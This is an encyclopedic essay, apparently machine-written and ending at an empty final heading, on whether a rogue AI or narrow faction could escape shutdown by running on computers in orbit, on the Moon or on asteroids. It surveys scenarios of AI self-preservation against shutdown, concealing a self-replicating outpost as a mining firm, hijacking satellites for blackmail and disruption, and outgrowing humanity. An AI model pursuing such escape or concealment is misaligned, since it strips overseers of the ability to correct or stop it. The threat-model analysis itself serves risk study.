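# Space as a Refuge for Rogue AI

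## What a refuge in space would have to provide

Space as a refuge for rogue AI is a scenario from the study of AI risk. In it, an AI that people want to switch off keeps running on computers in orbit, on the Moon, on an asteroid or beyond the Solar System, where nobody can stop it. The question is whether a copy in space could carry on if people shut down every data centre on Earth that runs the AI.

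An AI model is easy to copy because it consists of a very large file of numbers, called weights, and the software that runs them. A copy works as well as the original on any suitable computer. Providing the computers is harder, because they need electricity, a way to shed heat and replacements for parts that break. On Earth an industrial economy supplies all this, but in space somebody would have to ship up the equipment, or machines that could make it.

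A rogue AI is an AI system that acts against the will of the people responsible for it and resists shutdown. In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio instead defined a "potentially rogue AI" as an autonomous system that could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humanity. His definition doesn't specify who controls the system, so an AI that wrecked a country on its owners' orders could count as rogue.

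In that obedient case, the AI serves a narrow faction, a small group of people such as a company's leaders or a ruling circle, against everyone else's interests. *ai takeover using space assets*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats an AI acting for itself and a small group directing one as a single scenario. That seems right for the engineering, because chips wear out at the same rate whoever gives the orders. The politics differ a good deal. A faction can sign launch contracts and apply for licences in its own name, which a rogue AI cannot easily do, but a faction also has members living on Earth whom police can arrest.

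An outpost is a set of AI computers in space, together with the equipment that powers, cools and repairs them and produces what they need. It would grow from a seed, the first package of machines sent from Earth. A refuge is an outpost that can survive without Earth and that humans cannot shut down or destroy. Very modest outposts already exist, but no refuge does.

### Three conditions

To find refuge in space, an AI would have to keep running, need nothing from Earth, and be somewhere that nobody on Earth could reach it, whether by missile, radio command or a court order to its owner. Talk of an AI "escaping to space" tends to treat these three conditions as one, but a machine can meet one and fail the other two.

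A present-day satellite could keep an AI running for a while, but its replacement would have to be built on Earth and launched from there. Starcloud-1, a 60 kg test satellite launched in 2025, carries an Nvidia H100, a processor common in AI data centres on the ground. A satellite of this sort in a well-chosen orbit has sunlight nearly all the time and would keep computing even if every data centre on Earth shut down. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), an engineering and cost study, assumes that such hardware lasts five years, as Starlink satellites do, and that nobody replaces failed chips. At a failure rate of about 9% a year, 38% of the computing power would be gone by the end of that period. That rate comes from a cluster that Meta ran on the ground, so the rate in orbit could be higher or lower.

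The satellite is also exposed to attack. Forethought concludes that orbital data centres would be harder to steal data from than those on the ground but easier to destroy, since anyone with a telescope or radar can follow them. The Effective Altruism Forum post considers an extreme case, in which a superintelligent AI controls several hundred to several thousand hijacked satellites and attacks navigation, broadcasting and financial markets. The AI still loses, because several countries can track and destroy its satellites, it cannot replace them, and people on the ground can switch to backups and rebuild. Its position "can only degrade". This result depends largely on the premise that the AI has no factories or robots on Earth, so it is weak evidence about an outpost that could build new hardware.

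A Moon base supplied by cargo flights would do better at keeping the AI running, because robots or crews could replace failed boards and keep the computers in service for decades. But it would not be independent. People could shut it down without weapons by stopping the flights and waiting for its spare parts to run out. How long that would take depends on the stock of spares and on closure, the share of its own parts and materials that an industrial system can make.

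The opposite case is a silent probe, a small spacecraft that coasts away from the Sun with its transmitter off. Within a few years nobody might know where to look for it, and catching it would be a major project even for someone who did. But the probe would have trouble getting enough power to run an AI, because sunlight weakens with the square of the distance from the Sun, from 1,361 watts per square metre near Earth to about 50 at Jupiter and 1.5 at Neptune. A nuclear power source would help, but its output would fall over the decades. The probe could preserve a copy of the AI's weights, perhaps for a long time, but it could hardly run a large model and would have no spare parts. The copy could run again only if someone, or some machine, supplied working computers at the end of the journey.

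Independence is the only one of the three conditions that no spacecraft has met over the long run, because nobody has yet built one that makes all its own replacements. Even without this independence, an outpost that could keep computing in orbit for five years might be enough if the AI planned to wait until people had rebuilt their data centres and then transmit itself back down.

### The places, and what it costs to reach them

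Most satellites fly in low Earth orbit, up to about 2,000 km above the ground. Geostationary orbit is at 35,786 km, where a satellite circles Earth once a day and so stays above the same point on the equator. The only raw material in either orbit is other people's satellites and debris. The Moon has rock, metal oxides and, near its poles, ice. Near-Earth asteroids circle the Sun on paths that bring them near Earth's orbit. The main belt, between Mars and Jupiter, holds most of the Solar System's asteroids. Interstellar space, beyond all of these, is nearly empty, and the nearest star after the Sun is more than four light-years away.

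Distance is a poor guide to how hard these places are to reach, because a spacecraft coasts for nearly the whole journey and burns propellant only to change speed or direction. Engineers instead use delta-v, the sum of the changes in speed that the engines must supply. Climbing from the ground to low Earth orbit takes 9.3 to 10 km/s, more than most onward trips. From there, it takes about 4 km/s to reach either geostationary orbit or the most accessible asteroids, even though the asteroids are hundreds or thousands of times farther away.

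Small differences in delta-v matter because propellant has to push the rest of the propellant. Taylor, McDowell and Elvis (2018), in *A Delta-V map of the known Main Belt Asteroids*, start from the standard rocket equation:

starting mass ÷ arriving mass = e^(delta-v ÷ exhaust speed)

Hydrogen and oxygen engines expel their exhaust at roughly 4.4 km/s. At that speed, each tonne that arrives (empty tanks and engine included) requires 2.8 tonnes in low Earth orbit if the trip needs a total velocity change of 4.5 km/s, 3.9 tonnes if it needs 6 km/s and 6.2 tonnes if it needs 8 km/s. For a seed weighing hundreds of tonnes, the choice of destination could double the number of launches, which are hard to hide.

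| Place | Distance from Earth | One-way signal delay | Delta-v from low Earth orbit | Travel time | Sunlight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low Earth orbit | Up to 2,000 km | Under 0.01 s | None | About 10 minutes from launch | 1,361 W/m², almost without a break in some orbits |
| Geostationary orbit | 35,786 km | 0.12 s | About 4 km/s | About 5 hours | 1,361 W/m², with daily eclipses of up to 70 minutes near the equinoxes |
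| Moon's surface | 384,000 km | 1.3 s | About 6 km/s | 3 to 5 days | 1,361 W/m² with the Sun overhead; nights of two weeks at most sites |
| Near-Earth asteroids | A few million to over 300 million km | About 10 s to 17 minutes or more | About 4 km/s for the easiest; 6.65 km/s is typical | Months to about a year | Near Earth's level, varying along the orbit |
| Main belt | 165 to 645 million km | 9 to 36 minutes | Just under 7 km/s for the easiest; over 8 km/s for most | 1 to 1.6 years | 125 to 310 W/m² |
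| Interstellar space (nearest star) | 40 trillion km | 4.2 years | 8.8 km/s, barely enough to leave the Sun | About 75,000 years at Voyager 1's 17 km/s | Practically none between the stars |

These values assume chemical engines that fire in short, strong burns. Electric thrusters produce so little thrust that the trip takes months and requires more delta-v, about 6 km/s to geostationary orbit and 8 km/s to lunar orbit. They still use far less propellant because their exhaust is much faster. The long trip may not be a problem for a machine with no crew aboard.

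The table's 6 km/s for the Moon agrees with the comparison value in *Spectral properties of near-Earth and Mars-crossing asteroids using Sloan photometry* (2016), which gives 6.3 km/s for Mars. The figures for asteroids vary much more. *Ultra-Low Delta-v Objects and the Human Exploration of Asteroids* (2011) examined the 6,699 near-Earth objects known in March 2010 and found that the distribution of delta-v peaks at 6.65 km/s, slightly above the Moon's figure. Only 65 objects, about 1%, came in under 4.5 km/s. The return trip can also require little delta-v. The National Space Society's *Asteroid Orbits*, a chapter from an older NASA study of space resources, puts the round trip to the asteroid 1982 DB at under 4.6 km/s, compared with 9 km/s for the lunar surface.

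Most of the known asteroids that are easiest to reach are small. *How Many Ore-Bearing Asteroids?* (2013) gives a median delta-v of 8 km/s for the larger known objects and 6.4 km/s for the smaller ones, and attributes the gap to how astronomers find them. They detect a small asteroid only when it passes close by, which favours orbits like Earth's, so the known small asteroids are easier to reach than small asteroids in general. Asteroids on Earth-like orbits also drift past Earth slowly, and decades can separate one good launch window from the next. The wait would hamper pursuers as much as anyone setting up an outpost there.

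According to Taylor and colleagues, the main belt has about a million times the mass of the near-Earth asteroids, and about a thousand of its members are larger than the biggest near-Earth asteroid, which is 33 km across. But when they computed routes to some 700,000 catalogued asteroids, they found only 3,986 in the main belt that could be reached for less than 8 km/s and only four for less than 7, even assuming ideal timing. *Phobos and Mars orbit as a base for asteroid exploration and mining* judges most of the belt too hard to reach from low Earth orbit with present technology, and considers Mars orbit as a staging post instead. An established outpost might expand into the belt, but a first seed seems less likely to land there.

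### Who has raised the question, and where they disagree

The question became less abstract once companies began planning to run AI models in space. The start-up Starcloud and the builders of China's Three-Body Computing Constellation, a group of satellites made for computing, were early. Far bigger companies joined them in November 2025, when Google presented a project for solar-powered AI satellites and Elon Musk set out plans for SpaceX (Reason, 2025). JURIST's *Orbital data centers and the legal vacuum threatening AI governance* (2026) warned of AI systems in orbit that "cannot be easily shut down, sanctioned, or inspected". This overstates the legal problem, because the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 leaves a satellite under the jurisdiction of the state that registered it. It is also hard to reconcile with Forethought's finding that such satellites are easy to destroy. Forethought expects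 orbital data centres to supply no meaningful share of computing before 2030, but finds it credible that space could house much of what companies build in the decade after, provided that launch costs fall far enough and no transformative AI arrives first. If that happens, a rogue AI or a narrow faction would not have to put the first computers into space, because companies would already have done so for commercial reasons.

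People hold three views on this. One is that space would put an AI beyond human reach, because it has abundant sunlight and raw material, no army is stationed there, and an outpost that could build its own machines might grow faster than anyone could respond.

Others think a rogue AI would do better to stay on Earth, where the chips, factories and power stations already are. *Can we just pull the plug?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a sufficiently capable AI would hide its plans until it had code running elsewhere, on stolen computers or in the data centre of a rogue state. If so, people would have lost control well before any rocket was involved.

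On a third view, people would build the refuge for profit or military advantage and then hand it over to the AI, knowingly or not, so the AI would not have to escape. Forethought touches on this worry when it notes that cheap orbital computing probably depends on one launch company, SpaceX, which also runs a leading AI laboratory.

These positions differ on questions of fact that engineers and strategists can at least estimate. How much industry would an outpost need before it could do without Earth, and could that industry make computer chips? How many years would the chips it brought keep working? Could humans disable computers in Earth orbit, or destroy an outpost on the Moon or an asteroid, and would they act in time? Hiding on Earth is also risky for an AI, so the case for leaving depends on how the risks of hiding and leaving compare. The positions also differ on when the point of no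 return comes, after which humans can no longer regain control, whether or not they know it. Anyone who expects an outpost to depend on chips from Earth for fifty years will put that point very late, however far away the outpost is.

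## The case that space would put an AI beyond human reach

The view that an AI in space would be out of reach rests on four claims: machines need no air, food or return trip; most of the Solar System's energy and accessible raw material lies away from Earth; distance slows any response; and a small system that can copy itself can become a large one. Few people dispute the first. Even Centauri Dreams' *Building an Interstellar Philosophy* (2025), which expresses hope for a lasting human presence in space, acknowledges that machines are far ahead of people at using the resources there. The argument holds only if all four claims are true and nobody intervenes while the system is still small.

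### Moravec's robot factories

The roboticist Hans Moravec had made most of this argument by the late 1970s. *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine* (Moravec, 1978) begins with cost. Unlike robots, people in space need heavy machinery to imitate conditions on Earth. The Apollo programme put people on the Moon for $40 billion, while the Viking project landed machines on Mars for $1 billion. Moravec expected the ratio of machines to people in space to keep rising as the machines improved, until people were no longer needed. He also wrote that vacuum, radiation and extreme temperatures don't impair space probes, but this overstates how well modern AI chips would withstand those conditions.

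Moravec then imagined robot factories in the asteroids. Solar-powered machines would find ore and carry it to automatic plants, which would make metals, plastics and semiconductors. Robots would turn these into parts for more robots and plants, and would recycle whatever broke. He said the system would grow exponentially only if it reproduced faster than it wore out.

The condition is easy to write down. If each machine builds b new machines a year, and a fraction d of the machines fail each year, then after t years

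number of machines = starting number × e^((b − d) × t)

If machines last five years on average, d is 0.2. If each one builds a copy of itself every year, 100 tonnes of machines become about 300,000 tonnes in a decade. If a copy takes four years, the 100 tonnes become only 165, and if it takes ten years, the colony shrinks to 37 tonnes. An outpost that can copy itself will therefore not necessarily grow, and a modest change in how long its parts last can determine whether it does. The formula also assumes that the colony makes every part it needs. Tolley, in an essay on machine economies in space, expects advanced computer chips to limit such colonies at first, in which case growth would depend on deliveries from Earth.

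In 1978 Moravec was mostly describing a good investment, but by the 1990s he was also describing how it could go wrong. *Superhumanism*, Platt's 1995 interview for Wired, records his scenario. Companies run by robots move hazardous research and manufacturing to the asteroid belt, where no safety rules apply, and radio the encrypted results home. They can start with a small "seed colony", since the robots can build the rest from local ore and sunlight. Then one of the parent companies goes bankrupt, leaving its research division unsupervised. The result, in Moravec's words, is "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife". Competition makes these machines more capable than those on Earth, and they eventually want the planet for themselves. Moravec didn't think humanity would last long after that, but he was cheerful about it because he regarded the machines as our descendants.

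In this story, the AI is sent to space by its owner rather than escaping there. It does what it was built to do and becomes a danger when the owner goes bankrupt and disappears. But the colony survives only because it already makes all its own parts, so the story assumes the hardest engineering step has been achieved.

Moravec didn't think such machines would necessarily be out of everyone's reach, either. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994), he proposed building "police" clauses into the core rules of robot companies, so that law-abiding companies would jointly suppress an outlaw by force or by refusing it services. He suggested widening these clauses into a planetary defence if activity elsewhere in the Solar System threatened Earth. People facing an outpost might well have capable AIs of their own, which the simple version of the argument leaves out. Those AIs would help only if they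 were loyal, however, and the presence of one rogue AI is some reason to doubt the others.

### Schmidhuber and the pull of resources

In Moravec's account companies send the machines into space, but Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who directs a Swiss AI laboratory, thinks they would go of their own accord. He argues in Scientific American's *Falling Walls* that AIs that set their own goals will turn to space because it is hospitable to suitably designed robots and has far more to offer than the biosphere, which receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light. He made the same prediction to a United Nations audience, according to TelecomTV's *Moonshot*, saying that AIs will realise, as people did long ago, that most resources are "out there in space".

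The figure for sunlight is correct. Seen from the Sun, Earth is a disc 6,371 km in radius at a distance of 149.6 million km, so the share of sunlight that it catches is

π × 6,371² ÷ (4π × 149,600,000²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

or about one part in 2.2 billion. The case for raw materials is weaker. All the asteroids in the main belt together have about 3% of the Moon's mass, and Earth has roughly 2,500 times as much as the whole belt. What the belt offers is convenience. Its material comes in small bodies with weak gravity, so lifting it takes little energy, and nobody lives there to object.

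Schmidhuber also told a conference in 2016 that there would be trillions of self-replicating robot factories in the asteroid belt by 2050, according to Futurism's *AI Will Colonize the Galaxy by the 2050s*. No such factory exists yet, even on Earth. If the first one opened today, reaching a trillion by 2050 would take forty doublings, or one about every seven months.

An AI that only wanted to stay switched on could manage with a tiny part of the sunlight that misses Earth. Schmidhuber's numbers matter more for later, when an outpost that nobody had stopped might have more energy and machinery than the people trying to stop it.

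### An outpost disguised as a mining company

JordanStone, an astrobiologist at Imperial College London who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats this growth as a race. In his account, a single actor, human or AI, could gain lasting control over civilisation at any of three stages. The first is a contest for Earth, won with AI or self-replicating machines. If nobody wins it, a contest for the Solar System follows, and then one for the galaxy. He guesses that the first stage settles about 70% of the long-term future and the second about 30%, which leaves almost nothing for the third.

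The goal of the second stage is a Dyson swarm, a huge fleet of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. Machines would mine asteroids, turn the material into collectors, and use the extra power to mine more. This growth looks slow for a long time. Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg's 2013 plan for building a swarm out of Mercury gets 99% of the material in the last 4 of 31 years. By the astrobiologist's own figures, the area of the collectors grows about 80-fold in the first four years after the feedback begins. A rival who noticed only then would have to invest $40 billion to match an initial $500 million.

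A builder would therefore gain a lot from going unnoticed for a few years, and could try posing as an asteroid mining firm. Several such firms already exist, and American law allows them to keep what they mine. The collectors would be only millimetres thick, so telescopes on Earth would have trouble seeing them edge-on. The builder could also work on an asteroid on the far side of the Sun, or leave the collectors in plain view and say that they powered the mine. The writer who proposed this scenario is only about 20% sure that anyone could do this, and even then he doubts that it would work for long.

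One commenter objected that most of the technology doesn't exist. The people working on its separate pieces have little money and little contact with each other, and the commenter compared the gap between their work and a self-replicating factory in deep space to the gap between a medieval blacksmith and a modern battery plant. An effort larger than Apollo might close the gap faster, but nobody could run one without being noticed.

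This seems decisive against a company using today's technology. Tolley describes a plan by the start-up SpaceFab for a one-tonne craft that would scrape metal off an asteroid, melt it by induction and make some of its own tools on the spot. The company hoped to return a sample within about ten years and to have a mining craft five years later. It planned to fund this by first selling pictures from small space telescopes. Ventures of that size are very far from building a factory that copies itself.

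The objection is weaker if advanced AI comes first, as the scenario assumes, because AI might do much of the development in simulation and in ordinary laboratories. An honest mining company would then look suspicious in most of the same ways as a disguised one. Most asteroids are too far away for operators on Earth to steer machines remotely, so, as Tolley points out, the intelligence has to be on site. Nobody would therefore be surprised by a capable AI running an asteroid mine on its own.

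But if one actor has AI that good, others probably have it too, and they would be looking for this. Another commenter argued that anyone able to build self-replicating industry in space could also build it on Earth, where rivals would already be racing to do the same. The 20% is also an intuition about someone winning control of the Sun's energy. An outpost that only had to survive could be far smaller and easier to hide, although a good enough infrared telescope would still detect its waste heat.

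A narrow faction could own a mining company openly and would have to hide only its plans. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists races to grab resources beyond Earth, new weapons and AI-enabled autocracies among the problems that AI-driven research could cause within a few years.

### What makes a system hard to switch off

Secrecy is one of several ways a system can avoid being shut down. *Can't we just unplug it?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, was prompted by officials at Britain's foreign ministry who asked that question. It sets aside why an AI might resist and lists six properties that make any system hard to stop, including a computer virus, a bank or a wildfire: rapid growth in power, imperceptibility, robustness, dependence, defence and expansion. Enough of any one property can make a system hard to stop.

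Speed and imperceptibility reinforce each other, because people who notice a danger early have more time to respond. In space, they need even more warning because the journey is long. If an outpost doubles in size every seven months and a spacecraft takes a year to reach it, the outpost will be more than three times as large on arrival as it was at launch. The defenders would have to launch while the threat still looked small, and persuade their governments to fund the mission on that evidence.

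A robust system has no single point of failure, so an attacker has to find and disable many parts separately. A lone satellite is far from robust. An outpost spread over dozens of asteroids, with a copy of the AI's weights at each, would be robust, but it would first have to expand that far. The post singles out expansion because a system that replicates gains spare copies and the means of repair as it grows, and often goes unnoticed until it is large. The usual way to stop such a system is to remove the resources it needs, as firefighters do when they clear a strip of forest. Nobody can remove the rock and sunlight from the asteroid belt, but people can withhold chips for as long as the outpost has to import them.

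The fourth property in this account is dependence. Some systems, such as large banks and power grids, are hard to shut down because the people who need them will resist. An orbital data centre with millions of customers would have this protection. In this respect, a secret colony on an asteroid would be worse off than even an ordinary data centre, because it would have no users to defend it. An AI that wanted this protection would have to stay useful to people, which means staying in contact with Earth and in full view of it.

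An AI could defend itself with weapons, cyberattacks, lawyers, publicity and the threat of retaliation. It could use most of these just as well from Earth. Space would give it room to expand and a better chance of going unnoticed, though that chance would shrink as the outpost grew.

### Whether an AI would leave people alone

A more hopeful view is that an AI that moved to space would be no threat, because it would have no further use for Earth. One contributor to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) predicted that AIs "will leave the Earth, and never look back". The contributor reasoned that violence declines as science advances, because science depends on the free exchange of ideas, and that AIs would need a peaceful scientific attitude to adapt to the extreme conditions of space. But human scientists keep the peace partly because they need one another's results,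 and an AI that could do all its own research would not have that reason to be peaceful.

Bardi reaches a similar conclusion from ecology in *The Limits to AIs*. Two species that live on the same food in the same place cannot coexist for long. The biologist Georgii Gause showed this in 1934, when one of two microbes he kept in a flask died out. Bardi expects people and AIs to avoid this outcome because AIs will find better energy in space. A boundary like the treeline between forest and grass would then separate them. But a treeline stays where it is because trees cannot grow above it, and nothing similar keeps computers off Earth. Machinery on an asteroid would avoid the problems caused by damp and weather, but Earth has the factories, and its air and water carry heat away from chips much more easily than a vacuum does.

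One proposal is to give a superintelligence its own spacecraft. It assumes that any such system would try to acquire resources, whatever its final goals. Earth's resources are limited and people already use most of them, so the AI would come into conflict with humanity if it stayed. With advanced spacecraft, it would see better opportunities elsewhere and leave without being forced or tricked. The proposal's author offers this as a backup in case nobody learns how to give an AI human values, and admits that it depends on the AI having this drive to acquire resources.

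The usual reply is that a superintelligence wouldn't have to choose between Earth and space. It could mine Earth and send machines to the asteroids in the same year, and Earth's materials are closer. The proposal's own premise supports this reply. If the AI always wants more resources, it wants Earth's too, and spacecraft only add to what it can take. Moravec's scenario ends with machines that had gone to the asteroids coming back for the planet.

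Defenders of the hopeful view can answer that an AI would gain too little from Earth to bother with it. An AI that collected all the Sun's light except the part that falls on Earth would give up less than a billionth of its power. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has replied in an essay that a superintelligence would not give up even that little sunlight without a reason to. Similarly, very rich people don't give small sums to every stranger who asks, even though they would never miss the money.

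An AI could also do harm without attacking anyone. A swarm of solar collectors closer to the Sun than Earth is could block Earth's sunlight, leaving the planet dark and frozen if the swarm were built without regard for people. The AI would have to take care to avoid this, for example by keeping a gap in the swarm that followed Earth along its orbit.

Which side is right depends on what the AI wants. The hopeful view holds only if the AI wants limited resources and can find them in space, or cares at least slightly about people. Even a very small preference for people might be enough, since Earth's sunlight is worth so little to the AI. Schmidhuber thinks that some AIs will stay fascinated with life, but adds that this may last only until they understand it.

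The pessimists must assume that an AI would always want more resources and would place no value on people or on any bargain it had made with them. They must also assume that people couldn't make taking Earth a net loss for the AI. Nobody knows whether AI training tends to produce such goals, and a system trained on human writing could easily end up with a mixture of aims, some of them mildly friendly.

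Modest goals wouldn't make an AI safe either. An AI that wanted only to keep a few thousand computers running on an asteroid wouldn't need Earth's metal or sunlight, but it would have reason to worry that people on Earth could send weapons or build a rival AI. It might be content with disarming them. That would be far better than extinction, but people would still have lost control of their future.

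A narrow faction is a different case, because its members live on Earth and want to rule it. They would value an outpost for the power it gave them over everyone else, and an AI that served them faithfully would have no reason to leave.

The spacecraft proposal therefore looks too risky even to someone who thinks a peaceful departure is fairly likely. It would give the AI a seed, along with the launches and years of undisturbed growth that it would otherwise have to obtain by deceit. If the AI then turned out to want Earth too, people could not undo this.

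## The case that a rogue AI would do better on Earth

Earth already has almost everything an outpost would have to build in space, including mines, power stations and chip plants, as well as people who know how to run them. Some people who take rogue AI seriously therefore think space would be a poor place for it to look for safety or power. An AI that could industrialise an asteroid could probably also take over existing industry on Earth, and it would get much further in the same time by doing so.

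### Mines and factories that already exist

The argument came up on LessWrong in reply to the hope that a superintelligence would go into space and leave Earth alone. One participant granted that machines cope with space better than people do, but replied that an AI would also be better than people at digging strip mines, extracting minerals from the sea and covering land with solar panels. An AI could therefore find space easier than humans do and still find Earth easier than space. Mining companies, for example, know about the asteroids but still mine on Earth, in places such as Australia.

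Steelmakers produce nearly two billion tonnes of steel a year, while all the world's rockets put a few thousand tonnes into orbit in 2025. An AI that could use a thousandth of that steel would get more metal in a week than rockets carry into orbit in a year.

Earth also has workers. One philosophical analysis of power-seeking AI lists computing power, money, human labour and automated infrastructure among the resources such a system could use. Automated factories and power grids would be easier to take over than ones that need staff, and general-purpose robots would be especially valuable because they can build many other things. Where a job still needed people, the AI could pay, persuade or threaten them. An asteroid has no people, so any task the robots couldn't do would hold up the whole project.

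This argument gets stronger as companies automate more of the economy. But the AI could still fail, because chip plants cost billions of dollars and are hard to hide.

The comparison with Australian mines also leaves out the owners. A mine on Earth has managers and inspectors who can call the police, and an asteroid doesn't. An AI that had already defeated people, or had their permission, could choose whichever site was easiest to mine. One that was still hiding might accept a much worse site if nobody was watching it, but it would first have to launch a seed, which is about the most conspicuous thing it could do.

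Running computers may be an exception to Earth's advantage. In *Escape Velocity*, Leicht suggests that by 2031 Earth might no longer be the best place to build a data centre. Developers are running out of sites with cheap and quickly available electricity, and launches are getting cheaper. His argument covers where to run chips, but not where to make them.

Even companies that can draw on all of Earth's industry would have trouble getting some of the parts for an orbital data centre. Its satellites would exchange data through optical transceivers, which convert electrical signals into light and back. Policy Gradients' *A Wardenclyffe in Space*, which argues for giving such data centres a chance, says they would need far more of these, and better ones, than Starlink has. The United States, the world's largest economy, cannot currently make them at that scale. In 2025 Chinese factories made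 every transceiver in Google's clusters of its own AI chips, and two Chinese companies made about 70% of Nvidia's. A few hundred tonnes of machines on the Moon would be even further from being able to make them.

### The dispute over supply chains

A superintelligence might find ways to do without long supply chains. One LessWrong commenter thinks that many disputes about AI risk depend on how far it could do so, though the participants often don't say this. The commenter accepts that some future technology might remove the need for supply chains. The usual candidate is advanced nanotechnology, tiny machines that would build almost anything from local materials. But the commenter expects developing it to take at least a year of real-world experiments, however clever the AI is, because failed experiments use up time and materials.

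Without such a technology, an AI that wrecked human civilisation would also wreck its own means of support. The commenter expects power grids to collapse within days and the AI's machines to stop working within weeks or months. It might then need 300 to 3,000 years, or longer, before it could keep producing robots. To avoid this, the AI would first have to automate much of the economy, while people could still notice and object.

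An opponent answered with a thought experiment in which everyone on Earth dies, leaving one AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, running on a single chip with a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots. The robots collect more chips and panels from empty houses and data centres, and each new set runs another copy of the AI. They also build more robots from scrap. Solar panels can last 30 years, and the AI could make its chips last by keeping them cool and clean. It would have decades to learn how to make new chips, and could use methods too slow and expensive for any company to consider.

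The first commenter replied that the power would fail. That is a good objection if the AI needs a large data centre, but a weak one if it runs on a chip with its own solar panel. The disagreement therefore depends partly on how much computing a very capable AI would need. Today's leading models run on many chips at once, so the thought experiment assumes a large improvement in efficiency.

Earth is a better place for a rogue AI than space, whichever side is right. If the AI can't do without supply chains, it has to stay on Earth, where they are. If it can live off scrap, Earth has far more of it, including, by the opponent's estimate, hundreds of millions of usable chips. An outpost in space would have only what it had brought, so any loss would be serious. Nanotechnology could change this, since machines that built everything from local rock would also work on an asteroid. Earth would still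 have more material nearby, but the AI would no longer depend on its existing factories.

### Room to grow on Earth

An actor that wants to dominate the world needs only to outgrow its rivals. It might manage that on Earth, even though growth in space could draw on far more of the Sun's energy. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, made this point in a comment on the astrobiologist's three-stage account, in which a contest for Earth comes before a contest for the Solar System. He guesses, while saying he might be wrong, that Earth's economy could grow by enough factors of ten for one actor to gain a decisive advantage without going to space. If so, it is unclear how much the contest for the Solar System adds.

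Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) gives the reasoning. Once AI and robots can do all human work, a country can spend its output on more AI and robots, which produce more output. Growth might then speed up as the economy gets larger. If the growth rate is proportional to the economy's size, then after t years

size = starting size ÷ (1 − k × starting size × t)

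where k sets the pace. Take two economies, one twice as large as the other, with starting sizes of 1 and 2 and k at 0.01. After 40 years they have grown to about 1.7 and 10, so the larger is six times the size of the smaller. After 49 years they stand at about 2 and 100. A modest lead has become overwhelming, although both followed the same rule. The formula gives the larger economy an infinite size in year 50, so real growth would have to hit some limit before then.

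Most economists don't expect AI to accelerate growth this much. Trade also weakens the argument, because the countries left behind could trade with one another and grow as a bloc, so the leader would need to start with more than half of world output. Forethought worries more about copying, since a country that is behind can adopt inventions that the leader worked hard to make. A free society might not be willing to make the large, coordinated effort needed to prevent this, though a narrow faction that had seized the government might be.

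Forethought also considers whether a single company could do it, which is closer to a rogue AI's position. In its example, the company has $1 trillion of factories and equipment and nine months before rivals catch up with its AI, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion. To overtake the rest of the world in that time, the company's equipment would have to double every month, reaching $512 trillion. Forethought expects a doubling time of about a year soon after AI can do all human work, though it now thinks faster growth is more plausible than it did, if AI first improves itself very rapidly. At one doubling a year, the company would need almost nine years to reach $400 trillion, even if the rest of the world didn't grow. A rogue AI would probably start with much less than the company, unless it could take over existing equipment.

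Energy gives a rough idea of how much room an economy has to grow on Earth. People use about 20 trillion watts, and nearly 9,000 times as much sunlight reaches the planet. An economy could grow even further by using energy more efficiently. Heat would become a problem for people long before the economy used all that sunlight. If fission or fusion plants supplied sixty times today's energy use, their heat alone would warm the planet roughly as much as all the carbon dioxide that people have added so far.

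A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* thinks climate damage from rapid industrial growth is a much more important and plausible danger than a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun. Another, responding to *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, imagines AIs bribing politicians to legalise heat pollution and then spreading self-replicating factories across the ocean floor until the seas boil. That case is extreme, but an AI that never left Earth could still make the planet uninhabitable.

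The astrobiologist agreed with Davidson that the mechanism in space is much the same as on Earth, with one actor outgrowing everyone else. He said space might still matter because whoever got there first might be able to shut others out or defend the best resources, and because growth on Earth would eventually slow while an economy in space could keep growing. But he accepted that a second contest in space might not matter much, and said he was still trying to estimate how often the struggle would end on Earth.

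The astrobiologist was more confident in answering the commenter who expected that rivals would already be racing to build self-replicating industry on Earth. The commenter thought a year's head start would be decisive, so nobody with the technology would wait and let a rival get one. He replied that a country far behind could still overtake the leader by putting everything into solar collectors, especially if it already had mines and factories in space. No economy on Earth could compete with a finished swarm, but the country would first have to finish it with a richer rival watching. He also said that if he controlled a swarm run by an AI of roughly human ability, he would still fear a superintelligence on Earth.

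The two positions are compatible if the AI establishes itself on Earth first and expands into space later. Forethought points out that a lead won through better technology might not last, because the leader will eventually run out of things to invent and the others will catch up. If the leader has taken most of the Solar System's energy by then, its lead could become permanent. An AI following this path would already be powerful when it went into space, so it would have little need for a refuge.

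### What hijacked satellites could do

An AI might instead try to gain power on Earth by using the satellites already in orbit. The Effective Altruism Forum post about hijacked satellites examines what a superintelligence could achieve with little else. In this scenario, the AI controls commercial satellites from about 10 to 15 operators but has no access to well-protected military ones. It can also use the internet for simple tasks that a competent person could finish in under ten minutes, such as contacting someone or trading shares.

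The post distinguishes disruption (temporary chaos or loss of services) from coercion (lasting leverage over particular decisions) and control (a durable ability to set policy or run part of the world). It concludes that the AI could easily cause disruption and could coerce people within limits, but could gain control only briefly and in limited areas.

The disruption could be widespread because phone networks, stock exchanges and power grids rely on navigation satellites for precise time signals. Even so, losing GPS completely would cost the United States about $1 billion a day, roughly a tenth of what Covid-19 cost it. Big exchanges have backup atomic clocks, the best of which stay accurate enough for about eight months, but mobile networks are less well prepared. Satellites carry less than 5% of the world's communications, so most countries could switch to cables. Places that have few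 cables and get most of their television from satellites would be hit harder.

The GPS figure is for a single failure. Several failures at once, during a war or a financial crisis, could do more damage than their separate costs added together. But the effects would still fade as people switched to backup systems.

The AI would coerce people mainly with information. Images and radio measurements from hundreds of satellites could reveal government and company secrets, which the AI could use for blackmail or profitable trades. But the best commercial images show details about 30 cm across, too coarse to recognise a face or read a document, and governments could move sensitive work out of sight. The author thinks the AI would do better to keep up this quiet pressure than to attack openly, since an attack would show operators which satellites it controlled.

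The paper concludes that satellites are most useful to an AI that already has power on the ground. They could help it watch its opponents and interfere with their communications, but they couldn't replace the factories and forces it would need there.

### An AI that is losing

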